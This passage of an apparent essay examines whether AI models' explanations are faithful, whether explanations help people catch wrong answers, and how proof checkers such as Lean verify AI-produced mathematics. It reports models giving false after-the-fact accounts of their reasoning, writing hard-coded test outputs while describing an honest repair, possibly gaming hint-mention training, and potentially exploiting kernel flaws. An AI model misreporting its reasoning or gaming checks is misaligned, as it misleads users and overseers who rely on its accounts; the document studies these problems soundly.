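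When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is an excellent justification, because anyone can follow it and confirm the total, but it seems to be a false account of what the model did.

The difference between the method the model states and the one it uses would matter to someone who wanted to predict its mistakes. The sum 32 + 45 has nothing to carry, so a child who sometimes forgets to carry will still get 77. But if the model's rough total were 71 and it chose the closest number ending in 7, it would answer 67. A teacher who believed the model's explanation would not expect an error of ten in that sum.

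Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but it had to develop its own method for doing sums in a single pass. Similarly, a model that learned to describe scans from radiologists' reports could cite ragged edges even if it was responding to something else.

The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model could have done some carrying that the method missed. The explanation also came after a one-word answer. If the model had first written out the sum digit by digit, the carried 1 would have been in the text and could have affected what followed. The example is therefore good evidence against trusting explanations that a model gives afterwards, but much weaker evidence against trusting chain of thought. The researchers found chains of thought that matched the model's internal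 steps and others that didn't. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched its written ones. When it had to find the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that would lead to it.

Tracing is the most direct of these tests, but it took a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could do it for every patient.

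### Training for faithful reasons

If training can produce false explanations, different training might prevent them. Jia and colleagues tried several ways of weakening the direct path from question to answer during training, so that a model had to learn through its written reasoning. In one task, small models earned rewards for repairing faulty code so that it passed tests they could see. A model could cheat by writing code that listed the expected outputs, while describing an honest repair in its reasoning. After the new training, models revealed such shortcuts in their reasoning more often.

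Measuring the improvement is difficult. Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, one that mentioned influential hints 89.4% of the time and one that did so 54.3% of the time. One measure of whether the working was necessary ranked the two models in the wrong order, so they relied mainly on other measures.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, work out which earlier steps in a model's written reasoning logically support each new step, then measure how far the model also depends on earlier steps that don't. Reducing this hidden dependence through training did not make the answers less accurate. They also found only a weak and inconsistent connection between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. The patient can therefore infer little about whether the stated reasons are faithful from whether the answer is correct, or vice versa.

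Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose rewarding a model when its descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour. For 36 + 59, developers could train Claude to describe the two routes it uses, or train it to add by carrying, the method it currently describes. Either change would make its explanation true.

Zaman and Srivastava warn against training models to mention artificial hints. A model trained this way could learn to pass the test by writing "the professor's opinion influenced me" whenever a professor appears, and still not mention that grainy images make it answer "malignant". Tests of the training therefore have to include influences that the developers did not train on.

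### Whether models can report their internal states

A model would need some access to its own workings to give its real reasons without relying on what people usually write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for such access as mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information not available from that behaviour alone. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

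Jack Lindsey tested this more directly. He found the internal pattern that corresponds to an idea, such as text in capital letters, added it to a Claude model's activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model named the idea. For capital letters, it reported something intense and loud. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern.

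These reports are harder to interpret than they look. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria that Lindsey set out for a genuine report:

- it correctly describes the internal state;
- it would change if the state changed;
- the model does not infer the state from text it has already produced; and
- the report depends on a representation of the state itself, and is not just the state spilling into words.

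The last criterion is the hardest to meet. If researchers push a model towards the idea of loudness, it may write about loudness for the same reason it would write about any other idea active in it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* raises the related objection that models may only detect that something is abnormal, since they cannot reliably tell interference with their internal states from manipulation of their input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) mentions studies in which interference made models more likely to answer "yes" in general. It also mentions evidence of the opposite error, in which the planted idea registers in a model's internal activity but the model denies it.

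*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that found a clear case of models failing to report an internal state when asked. Researchers planted a pattern associated with pain, which changed the models' behaviour and was still detectable at the point where a model formed its answer. Models could learn to name the pattern without error, but without that training they reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

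Even if a model correctly reported that its internal activity represents a grainy image and a ragged edge, the patient would still need to know which of them made it answer "malignant". The tests with planted ideas mostly don't measure whether a model can identify the cause of its answer.

### People who give the wrong reasons

People are not always good at identifying the reasons they used either. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their studies, in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour much as an observer would, using general theories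 about what causes such behaviour.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some who missed the swap justified their supposed choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

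Critics have defended human self-knowledge. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978 that they had asked people to report influences that the design of the experiments hid from them. A shopper sees only one arrangement of stockings, so she can't observe that shoppers in general favour the right. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report much more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain it later. This is also a reason to test chain of thought separately from explanations given afterwards. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but an interviewer first helped some people recall in detail how they had chosen, and those people noticed 80% of the swaps.

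A chick sorter or a radiologist can be wrong about how she reaches her judgments and still have an excellent record. A false explanation is therefore not enough reason to reject an answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Philosophers who think a source must give its real reasons have to accept this for machines or else reject much of what people tell them.

But it gives nobody a reason to believe a machine's explanation, just as a neighbour's faulty thermometer doesn't make one's own more accurate. Zerilli and colleagues accused critics of opaque AI of applying a double standard. The charge is fair when people demand faithful reasons from a program, but not from a doctor, before they will believe its answer. It does not apply to a patient who wants to know whether her grainy image caused the result, because she needs a faithful account whoever gives it. The right response to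 the experiments is to be less confident in self-reports from both people and machines.

Giving a reason can lead a person to start using it. A radiologist who tells colleagues that she goes by ragged edges will have to explain herself if she clears the next ragged nodule, so she may begin to act as she said she did. Current chatbots face little pressure of this kind, though the training that Pres and colleagues propose might supply it. But it should be easier to find out when a model's reasons are false than when a person's are, because researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, with and without a hint, and no trial affects the next.

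### Predicting answers from reasons

Faithful reasons should help people predict how a model's answers will change when the facts change. Researchers could test this on several hundred diagnoses from a chatbot. For each patient, they would prepare some versions of the file that change a fact the chatbot had cited, such as the ragged edge, and others that change something it had not mentioned, such as the doctor's opinion in an old email. Forecasters would then predict which changes would alter the diagnosis.

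One group of forecasters would read the chatbot's own reasons. Another would read reasons for the same diagnosis written by a different model that didn't know how the chatbot had reached it. The second group is essential because any competent paragraph about tumours would help people make better guesses. The test would need both easy and hard cases, and some influences unlike any the developers had used in training. Doctors could take the same test with their own diagnoses.

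If the chatbot's own reasons led to much better forecasts, including forecasts about what it had left out, then such a system could give its reasons, at least for questions of that kind. If they helped only with familiar kinds of hint, the developers would have taught it only to mention hints. If the other model's reasons worked just as well, the patient could still ask her radiologist to check the chatbot's paragraph as an argument, but she would have no grounds to believe it described how the chatbot reached its answer.

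## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A chatbot's reasons could help a patient even if they don't describe how it reached its answer. They would help if reading them led her to accept more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

People can trust a system more, or agree with it more often, without relying on it more appropriately. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and she decides which to accept. These invented counts show how she might do without explanations, with explanations that are merely persuasive, and with explanations that tell her something useful:

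| Explanations | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 12 | 68 | 64 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Useful | 66 | 2 | 68 | 84 |

With persuasive explanations, she accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so she can no longer tell them apart. She still makes ten more correct decisions than she did without explanations, because most of the answers are right and she now accepts nearly all of them. With useful explanations, she accepts the same number of answers as she did without explanations, so a researcher who measured only agreement would think the explanations had made no difference.

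*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that this standard judges people by results they couldn't have known. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow the system even when it turns out to be wrong. The paper proposes asking instead whether she relies on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is a fairer way to judge a person, but acceptance rates over many answers still show whether an explanation gave her useful information.

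### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people solved logic problems and judged whether texts were positive or negative, with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. People and AI together did better than either alone, but Fok and Weld point out that this also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

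*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written by language models. The 308 participants had help from a fictional model called Theta in answering hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

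| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without links, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by nearly 5. People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers. With explanations but no links, right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and wrong ones 5.51.

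People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million. This wariness protects people only as long as models keep making mistakes that readers can spot.

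In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.1, advise 240 people on whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The model was right about 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations therefore led to slightly more correct decisions, but there was no sign they helped people spot errors. People would have done better to follow all the advice, since even the best group got only 67% of its decisions right.

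Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two matched, people followed the overall advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not they matched.

The average effect across many studies is small too. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved people's decisions by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the car experiment, this would have meant about one more correct decision per 100. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations and may have been zero. The analysis covers explanations such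 as lists of the features that mattered most, so it is weaker evidence about the paragraphs chatbots write.

Explanations might help more if people found out afterwards whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. People using AI did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when they got explanations but no feedback. When they got both, they did better by 0.3, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain this result. If feedback does matter, radiologists who see biopsy results could learn when to believe an explanation, but a patient could not learn this from a single diagnosis.

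### Length, fluency and stated confidence

Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Explanations designed to persuade don't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI system's predictions made more accurate decisions than the system did. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among those who saw persuasive ones.

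Training a model to write responses that people prefer may make its wrong answers harder to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used AI models in place of human readers to judge a small model's answers to school mathematics problems. Of the wrong answers that the judges had accepted before reading the working, they caught 72% after reading it when the answers came from an early version of the model, but only 60% when they came from a version that had been through this training. There is much less evidence from human readers. When 19 students judged answers to harder problems, they were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it, a difference too small to mean much in a group of that size.

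People also respond to stated confidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Each verdict came with the system's certainty as a percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that certainty did not predict whether a verdict was right, but people used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Relying more on the high-certainty verdicts was sensible, and it could have helped if the percentages had been well calibrated. However, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust without making their decisions more accurate.

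### Displayed reasoning

A chain of thought looks more like someone working through a problem than an ordinary explanation does. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested its effect on five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. Each person judged eight answers to very hard science and mathematics problems, and four of the answers were wrong.

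| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but their figures don't support this. Acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed the same. They also conclude that only arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right from wrong. This idea is promising, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% about three times in ten.

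Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the full chains of thought, even though a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards.

In November 2026, Lack and colleagues argued that displayed reasoning can lead people to defer to AI. They think phrases about assuming and reconsidering make a model seem to think, and people who believe AI is superior to them then treat it as an authority. They want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their account of why people defer is a theory, and they report no experiment of their own. They also concede that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

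Its claims about medicine rely on other people's experiments, which mostly used other kinds of explanation. In one, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts said that "the model must know something I don't". In another, about skin disease, laypeople who saw explanations were more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. These studies show that some people defer too much, but not that the appearance of reasoning causes them to.

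*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closer, since it showed people flawed chains of thought. People who trusted and agreed with the model more also detected fewer errors. But someone who misses an error has less reason to disagree, so the missed errors may have caused the trust. Palod and colleagues' results don't fit the theory well either, because people who saw a chain of thought accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw none. Researchers could test the theory directly by presenting the same steps as either first-person thoughts or an impersonal list, then measuring how much understanding people attribute to the model and how many wrong answers they accept.

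### When an answer is cheap to check

Fok and Weld propose that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. Someone who doubts this has to solve the maze herself, but if the system also draws a route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. (If it does, there may still be another way through.)

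Explanations like this can make even a bad system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels 80% of images correctly and a system that labels only 10% correctly. If its explanations let her recognise every correct label, she can accept those and label the other images herself. The share she gets right will be:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Most explanations are much less helpful. A heat map of the patient's lung might expose an obvious mistake by highlighting something outside the lung, but if it highlights the nodule, she still doesn't know whether the nodule is malignant.

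Fok and Weld looked at 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they thought explanations let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the two together did not do better, and in the remaining three, including both of Bansal's tasks, it was unclear whether explanations had contributed. The pattern is striking, but the results were already out when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking.

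Later experiments give the proposal some support. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding links to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and increased agreement with right ones by 6. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of this difference may be because more careful people click more links.

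Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting two documents on the same screen as each claim, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and written explanations made no detectable difference to either figure. But 83% of the group without written explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them. The explanations may therefore have replaced some of the checking. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

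*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which re-analysed two earlier studies, gives a reason to think the proposal is too strict. Explanations reliably helped people spot fake hotel reviews, even though Fok and Weld think explanations don't let people check the AI's answers in that task. Explanations hardly helped people judge whether product reviews were positive, because they added little information that people didn't already have. An explanation might therefore help by adding a relevant clue, even if it doesn't settle the answer. But if the AI was much better than people at spotting fakes, people could also have improved just by deferring to it more.

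### Consequences for the four views

Process reliabilists should look at what share of the answers people accept are right. In the invented example, 82% of the answers the patient accepts are right when she gets no explanations, compared with 80% with persuasive explanations and 97% with useful ones. Persuasive explanations give her more true beliefs but make her way of forming beliefs slightly less reliable.

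Reductionists would count a convincing explanation as evidence only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Kim and colleagues found that people gave nearly equal ratings to explanations for right and wrong answers, which suggests that people often can't use an explanation as evidence that an answer is right. But the researchers had asked a model to argue for each answer, and explanations of a model's spontaneous mistakes might be less convincing.

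On the assurance view, it matters that a hearer can challenge what she is told. In the same experiment, when wrong answers came with an explanation but no links, the share that people wanted to follow up with a question fell from 65% to 28%. Explanations could also sway the person who vouches for an answer. If a radiologist approves a chatbot's diagnosis because its explanation persuaded her, the patient can blame her for a mistake, but her approval does little to check the diagnosis.

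The experiments are most awkward for those who demand an explanation, since people who received reasons sometimes accepted more wrong answers. Defenders can reply that reasons justify a belief only when the hearer assesses them properly, so the mistakes of careless readers don't refute their view. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a user may accept a right answer because she examined the evidence or because the interface encouraged her to defer. Her behaviour would look the same in both cases. The defenders' reply is fair, but it means that giving reasons does little for a patient who can't assess them.

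### Varying the cost of a check

Most of these experiments varied whether people saw an explanation, but not how easily they could check the answer. A better experiment would vary both. Researchers would collect a current chatbot's answers to several hundred medical questions, including mistakes it made on its own. Before the experiment, a separate group would check each answer and record how long it took, so that nobody could decide afterwards which answers were easy to check.

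Participants would see the answer alone, with a short explanation, or with a longer, more fluent explanation that added no information. In each group, some people would have the decisive passage from a medical guideline next to the answer, some would have to find it in a forty-page document, and others would not have it. Half would learn after each decision whether they had been right. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 45% would require about 1,600 judgements of wrong answers in each group, sixteen times as many as Palod and colleagues had.

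If explanations made people accept fewer wrong answers only when the passage was easy to find, this would strongly support Fok and Weld's proposal. If they did so even without the passage, the explanations themselves would be giving people useful information. If they made people accept more right and wrong answers alike, however easy the answers were to check, reading a chatbot's reasons would not help a patient spot its mistakes.

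## Can an independent check take the place of reasons?

Suppose a program outputs that 8051 is 83 times 97, and nobody can explain how it got this answer. A hearer can check it by multiplying 83 by 97. Once she has done so, she doesn't need to know the program's record or who is responsible for it. Philosophers who think a source must give its reasons before anyone takes its word would not object, because she isn't taking the program's word.

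Finding the factors is harder than checking them. Someone who tried the prime numbers in order would reach 83 on the 23rd division, whereas the check takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. For the product of two 20-digit primes, trying primes in order would take more than 200 million billion divisions, but a person could check the answer on paper with 400 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding. Faster methods of finding factors reduce this difference but don't eliminate it.

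Some answers are harder for the hearer to check. If the program's answer is that 8053 is prime, she has no factors to multiply and must test all 24 primes up to 89 as divisors herself. For a much larger prime, the program could supply a certificate, meaning some extra numbers that make the claim quick to check. Similarly, a proof of a theorem may take years to find, but a competent reader can usually check it much faster.

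### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Nobody could check their proof by reading it. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer for more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a counterexample.

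The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, so that a person could go through all of it, but no one had gone through the computer's part. Tymoczko thought they had to either drop this requirement or admit that they knew the theorem partly through an experiment with a machine. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, so brilliant that colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

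Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. This seems right, and even a proof that people can survey may contain a mistake. Alfred Kempe published a readable proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and it took eleven years for anyone to point out its mistake in print.

Tyler Burge (1998) rejected Tymoczko's other conclusion, that knowledge gained from a computer proof must be empirical. A mathematician also uses her eyes to read an ordinary proof, but what she sees only gives her access to the argument and isn't one of her reasons for believing the theorem. Burge thought reading a computer's output could work the same way. Intelligible output is a sign of a rational source, in the machine or behind it, and people are entitled to believe such a source unless they have reason to doubt it. Someone could therefore know the theorem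 a priori, meaning that her justification doesn't depend on observation.

Burge's argument is about what kind of justification the hearer has, and it doesn't settle how much she should trust a particular machine. In 1998, a computer that reported a successful check had usually performed one. But a language model can write an intelligible proof of a false theorem, and anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt its next proof until someone checks it.

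In 2005, Georges Gonthier translated the whole proof of the four-colour theorem, including the computer part, into a form that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. This removed most of the original worry about the proof, because mathematicians no longer had to trust a program written for one theorem.

### How a proof checker works

Many mathematicians now use a proof checker called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), and the mathematician Peter Scholze later wanted it to convince him that one of his own results was right. Checking a theorem takes four steps:

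1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often with shortcuts for routine steps.
3. Lean expands the shortcuts into a complete proof.
4. A small program called the kernel compares every step of the complete proof with fixed rules of logic.

Lean treats a proof of "if a number is even, its square is even" as a function. Given a proof that 6 is even, the function returns a proof that 36 is even. If someone gives the function a proof that 7 is odd instead, Lean's kernel rejects the step. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a professor, a language model or a lucky guess.

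A proof can still have gaps. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and a later theorem may depend on the missing part. A command that lists all of a theorem's assumptions will expose this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and recommends a stricter test for them. Someone trustworthy first writes the statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions, and runs the proof through several kernels.

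Users still have to trust the kernels. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule for halving and tripling whole numbers always leads to 1. Lean accepted it because of a flaw in the kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a report of the flaw (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated flaw. Release notes in *The Lean Language Reference* describe another false proof that got past both kernels. An honest mathematician would be unlikely to stumble on the July flaw, since exploiting it meant bypassing the part of Lean that normally screens what reaches the kernel. An AI system that developers had rewarded for any accepted proof might well find it.

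*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel now included with Lean that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Con-leche can recheck Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This check is useful despite its apparent circularity, because a mistake in con-leche's design would go unnoticed only if a flaw in the official kernel happened to hide it. The proof also assumes that the set theory it relies on is consistent.

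### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people intended. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean version looked right, but it required only that subtracting the number from the sum of two primes give 0, rather than that the sum equal the number. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof, although anyone who tried the number 20 would have noticed the problem.

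Karazoupis did this on purpose, but a milder version may have happened unintentionally in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, a little under half of them with Lean versions. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some of the Lean versions appeared to prove less than the papers claimed, though he had not confirmed this himself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

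OpenAI quickly withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean versions are more reliable. About 55% of the papers had no Lean version, so if errors were equally common with and without Lean, all three would come from that group about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The three also shared an error, so they count as little more than one case. The way Lean's kernel works is a much better reason to trust the papers that have a Lean version.

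Commelin says that human experts have to read the Lean code to confirm that a statement means what it should. They need to know both Lean and the subject, but they can skip the proof and read only the statement and its definitions. They can also test the definitions on familiar cases, as with the number 20. Like the scientists who tested AlphaFold2, they can take responsibility for their work without knowing how the AI system reached its result.

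Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. AI systems often translate written proofs into Lean, and the Lean version can differ from the original. They show that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. Readers who hope to learn from the written proof therefore shouldn't assume that Lean has checked it. But if the formal statement is the right one, the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the written proof is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but an expert can compare the written and formal versions of a single statement without one.

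Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true of most people who hear about such a result, including those who can't read Lean. But they defer to experts only on whether the statement is right, and anyone who doubts the rest can run the kernels again. Hardwig thought a sound chain of appeals to authority had to end with someone who has the evidence. For a Lean-verified result, the chain ends with a complete proof in a public file, even if nobody has read it.

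### Three results from 2026

The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that take one point in space to another using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that it never sends *any* two points to the same place. In July 2026, mathematicians using the AI model Claude Fable found a map that does. It sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

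- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of its image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two also need only fractions. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer, but it is routine algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was harder. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which had to vanish, and the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

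The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that no counterexample existed. A reader who worked through the fractions could resolve the conflict without deciding which source to trust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the example with Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean.

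OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture says, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. A day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. To find out the purpose of one part of the construction, she needed an AI model to piece the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She and her colleagues had good reason to believe the theorem before they could follow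 its proof.

The remaining case concerns a US standard from 2000 for digital signatures, which let people confirm who sent a message. The standard lists mathematical curves, each derived from a long number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to hide a weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation until then was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

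Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports using a separate program to confirm that if the generator is started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd number it produces is the seed of P-256, one of the standard's curves. A seed has 160 binary digits, so even a search through the first 7,000 or so numbers generated from every second of two years would have less than a one in 10³⁶ chance of hitting a given seed by accident. The people who remembered the joke were wrong, although they had been in a much better position to know and could give their reasons.

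Even with the check, nobody knows why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds the generator produced. Valsorda could still put an upper limit on how much choice this might conceal. Someone free to choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 valid seeds after it, would have had about a billion options (2³⁰), while the best-known way to plant a weakness could have needed about 2⁷⁰.

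### Checked but not understood

Someone who has checked the arithmetic knows that the Jacobian conjecture is false but may not know why. Tao tried to explain it with as few "miracles" as possible. His explanation begins with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. A map that multiplies such pairs therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. The counterexample likewise sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0).

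Neighbouring pairs don't collide in this way. If the linear factor is (t − 1), a small change to the pair moves its root only slightly, so anyone who sees the new cubic can tell which root came from the linear factor. It is harder to choose pairs that together form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found one kind of choice that works and verified it by calculation, but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, tried another approach, which explains why certain terms appear in the map but not why they have those coefficients.

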